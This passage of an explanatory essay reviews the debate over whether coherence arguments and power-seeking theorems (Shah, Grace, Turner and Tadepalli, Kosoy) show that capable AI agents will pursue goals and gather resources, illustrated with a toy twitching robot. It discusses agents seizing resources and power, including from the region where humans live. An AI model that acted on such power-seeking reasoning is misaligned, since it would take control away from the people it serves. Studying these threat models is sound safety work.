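One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument needs two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the argument has to give a reason for this. The second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things, such as gathering resources. On this reading, Shah had only pointed out that the first part can't be left out. For example, an agent that wanted to avoid all planning and act at random could satisfy that desire perfectly without gathering anything.

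The commenter agreed that training could supply the missing part and that developers already train AI systems this way, especially when they base rewards on automatic checks of the results. For this and other reasons, the commenter expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, which the commenter considered important for AI safety.

I think Yudkowsky gave a good reason to expect few twitch-first robots from training that grades outcomes, but his reason includes a prediction about how developers will train their systems. Shah had already said that the argument for danger needed a fact of this kind about the people or processes that build agents.

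Commenters then disagreed about whether Shah's title, which denies that coherence arguments entail goal-directed behaviour, is false. One said that it was false and had misled many people, although the essay itself made a valid point. The commenter who had split the argument in two defended the title, arguing that coherence arguments usually start from an agent that does well by its own preferences, whatever those are, and that nobody can prove from this that the agent pursues outcomes. The commenter added that the proof would work if "coherent" meant "good at bringing about future outcomes", but would then be partly circular.

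A critic objected to the title, saying that people use "coherence arguments" for a wide class of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that many of these do entail goal-directed behaviour. The title's defender replied that a forecast about developers was never part of that class.

That part of the dispute is about a name, but the defender also gave an example of real disagreement. In it, a class of teenagers trades on a pretend stock market. They want prices to match their favourite funny numbers and don't care whether they end the lesson with fake money. Anyone who did want the money could easily profit from the inconsistent prices, so the market would not look coherent. The critic replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded coherently.

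The critic's reply assumes that pupils who run out of money have to stop trading. If the teacher gave them more at the start of every lesson, the odd prices could last all term. Similarly, a factory that replaced its least productive machines would remove robots that put twitching first, but such robots might be kept if they were used as toys.

### Goals outside the training environment

Training on outcomes might also fail to produce an agent that cares about outcomes in every setting. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues this for programs trained to win at chess. Such a program chooses its moves as if it wanted to win, but it doesn't look for more games to win or try to unsettle a human opponent, because its training never rewarded such things. Many utility functions match "trying to win" when the only options are legal chess moves, but few of them still match it in the wider world.

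We can count the possibilities for a robot that has a fourth action, "shout", and always twitches in training because its wire is never cut there. Without twitch, the robot has a choice on four menus: the three pairs of beep, repair and shout, and the menu of all three. It could respond to these menus in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways, and all 24 get the same score in training. The robot repairs whenever it can in only two of them. The count doesn't give us probabilities, because a training method may favour simple rules, and both "repair if you can" and dictionary order are simple.

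An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, replied to the chess argument. The employee had worked on a MIRI essay that used chess to answer two common objections: that AI will never be better than people at cognitive tasks, and that it will never pursue goals robustly over long periods. On this view, chess programs do pursue a goal, and are safe because their outputs are so limited that people could check every possible move in advance. The critic answered that the deciding factor is how narrow the training is, because a language model trained to play chess could produce almost any text but would not develop the goal of winning.

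Neither of them offered an experiment to settle this. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, support part of the critic's case by pointing out that a reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue that reward in new situations. MIRI's reply is stronger for future systems, because developers are building ever richer virtual training environments. In the robot's case, a richer environment would be more likely to include a cut wire.

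### Pressure without entailment

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, argued that coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more probable without entailing it. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, coherence alone never rules out a behaviour. Grace thought this was a very weak claim, because coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She also argued that a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour may not describe what is happening inside it. She gave the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees.

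In another example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Some utility function fits these purchases. But if the assistant in fact wants the owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

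Grace named three sources of such pressure: the agent's efforts to reform itself, makers or selection processes that make it more coherent, and competition from coherent rivals. She concentrated on self-reform, which she expected to make an agent less wasteful while keeping it close to its starting point. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls might end up valuing it at exactly twelve, but it probably wouldn't acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Since AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about money, points or clicks, she expected few of them to reform themselves into twitching robots.

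The twitch-first robot has no preferences that its behaviour could frustrate, so it has no reason of its own to change. Grace accepted that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to such a creature, but its makers may still want to change it. She imagined an AI that pays $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays although its owner would refuse to pay $13. The AI may be perfectly coherent, but it and its owner together could have done better. Similarly, an owner who wants the limb to move has a reason to rename the repair action "adjust", so that the robot chooses it before "beep".

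Grace didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She noted that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

### Shah's answer

In the comments under the AI Impacts essay, Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He was objecting to the claim that a superintelligent agent must care about things because rationality requires it. He doubted, for example, that "caring about things" accurately described GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He thought the argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but that we have then assumed a goal from the start.

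Grace then distinguished having goals weakly (being drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time) from having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that coherence arguments could explain how an agent moves from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how large the effect was. He thought the weak point was the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. Grace thought the pressure probably didn't exist for agents with no goals at all, and the twitch-first robot has none.

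At the time, the title of Shah's essay used "imply" where it now uses "entail". Rob Bensinger suggested the change in the same thread because "imply" can mean "make likely" in everyday speech, and Shah was not denying that weaker claim.

Richard Ngo raised a different objection to Grace. He thought nobody could yet say what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. If we define preferences by behaviour, every agent counts as a coherent maximiser, and we don't know enough about cognition to define preferences any other way. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Theorems about health points might hold within the game, but they wouldn't tell us much about human health.

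Daniel Kokotajlo answered that proving doctors should treat injuries as a loss of health points would be a great advance in triage. Ngo agreed, but said the points wouldn't help design an artificial liver. Ngo's objection matters more for Grace's argument than for the selection table above, which compares only the robots' movements and doesn't require identifying any preferences inside them.

### Theorems about power

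Some mathematical results seem to show that capable agents will seek resources or power whatever their goals are. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to prove something like this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A reader commenting on Shah's essay explained that their theorem assumes additional resources allow the agent to reach a strictly higher utility. The agent's best strategy then uses those resources, even if they come from a region whose fate it doesn't care about, such as the one where humans live.

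The reader noted that Shah and Taylor's twitching robots seem to violate the assumption. Under Taylor's function with γ = 1/3, a robot that can always twitch already gets the highest possible total, 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so spare motors would not increase it.

With γ = 1/4, the twitch-first robot with a rank utility and a cut wire would double its total from 4/3 to 8/3 if someone else repaired the wire. But as we saw earlier, it would be worse off if it spent a step repairing the wire itself.

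In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alex Turner and colleagues instead asked what is best under most reward functions. In one of their examples, the video-game character Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, surviving is best in four of the six possible orders.

Turner said in the thread under Shah's essay that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, but not for most. He said a theorem that covered every utility function would prove too much. His results also concern agents that are rewarded for states and care about the distant future, whereas the rank utility and Shah's function score actions, and the rank utility must discount the future steeply.

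### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli extended these results to agents that don't choose optimally. Let p(A | θ) be the probability of an outcome in the set A when the decision process has the setting θ, which might be a list of rewards. Write φθ for the same setting with its entries rearranged, for example by swapping the rewards for the ghost and the cherry. The process is retargetable from A to B if there is a single rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

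if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

This asks less of a process than the earlier symmetry condition on planners, since it restricts only the settings that favour A.

The proof works by counting. The rearrangement turns each setting that favours A into one that favours B, and never turns two different settings into the same one. So among all the rearrangements of a given setting, at least as many favour B as favour A. If n such rearrangements exist and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. For Pac-Man, n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's reward with that of either fruit.

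Suppose a robot has a cut wire, and that beeping leads to one final state while repairing makes three others reachable. A process that picks the state with the highest reward is retargetable from the single state to the other three, and at least three times as many settings favour repairing as beeping. The twitch-first rule beeps under every setting, so no rearrangement can make it repair. Turner and Tadepalli similarly give a process that always takes the same action as an example of one that isn't retargetable.

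The result doesn't hold for the twitch-first rule because the rule favours beeping whatever the rewards are. Ignoring the rewards wouldn't be enough on its own. A process that chose one of the four final states at random would also ignore them, but it would repair the wire three times in four.

The conclusion can also reverse when rewards are for actions. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with five possible actions at the start, and suppose that every action except climbing down kills the player. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest, four times as many settings favour a fatal action as favour climbing down. If rewards depend on what the player eventually sees, most settings favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if people can retarget it only between actions.

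The theorem applies to training too, since a training process takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli argue that a process is retargetable only if it explores enough. DQN, an early method for training agents to play video games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for later rooms could not have affected what it learned. A twitch-first robot could survive training for the same reason. If mending the wire takes 20 repair commands in a row, a robot that chose between beeping and repairing by tossing a coin would mend it in only one out of 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million, and the trainer could not reward it for mending the wire until then.

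Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so will eventually produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward. If so, better methods should also remove the twitch-first rule more reliably, as long as trainers reward outcomes. But "most" here means most rearrangements of a reward function, and trainers don't choose among those at random. Turner had conceded in the thread that real rewards might not come from the distribution he assumed, though he thought this didn't matter much.

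### Kosoy's lesson

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed Shah's essay and agreed that every policy maximises some utility function. She doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. As she understood him, he meant that a goal-directed agent must maximise expected utility, so expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for such agents. She admitted that this conclusion is also empty without further constraints. She took this as a reason to look for better assumptions, because the setting of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour.

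Kosoy also resisted the idea, which she attributed to Shah, that we should make AI safe by building it without goals. She argued that people may need powerful AI to defend them against dangerous AI, and that this defence would require sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world. She considered the ability to make such plans goal-directed almost by definition. She thought researchers would still need to understand goals, because even a system that nobody designed to have them might develop them.

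Shah replied that he didn't believe we should do without goal-directed systems altogether. He had also come to think powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, because training large networks by reinforcement learning now seemed more likely to produce it. But he denied that planning requires a goal. Google Maps finds routes to people's destinations, and it doesn't try to acquire resources.

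Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent agent builds its own model of the world. A good enough model will show that resources are useful for almost any purpose. She didn't think it mattered much whether a person carried out the plan, because someone who follows a plan without understanding it is in effect an extension of the machine that made it.

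A twitch-first robot could have such a model and still beep, but nobody could use it for the defence Kosoy had in mind. The builders of a defensive system would have to connect its knowledge to its plans, and would presumably reject any design that chose plans alphabetically.
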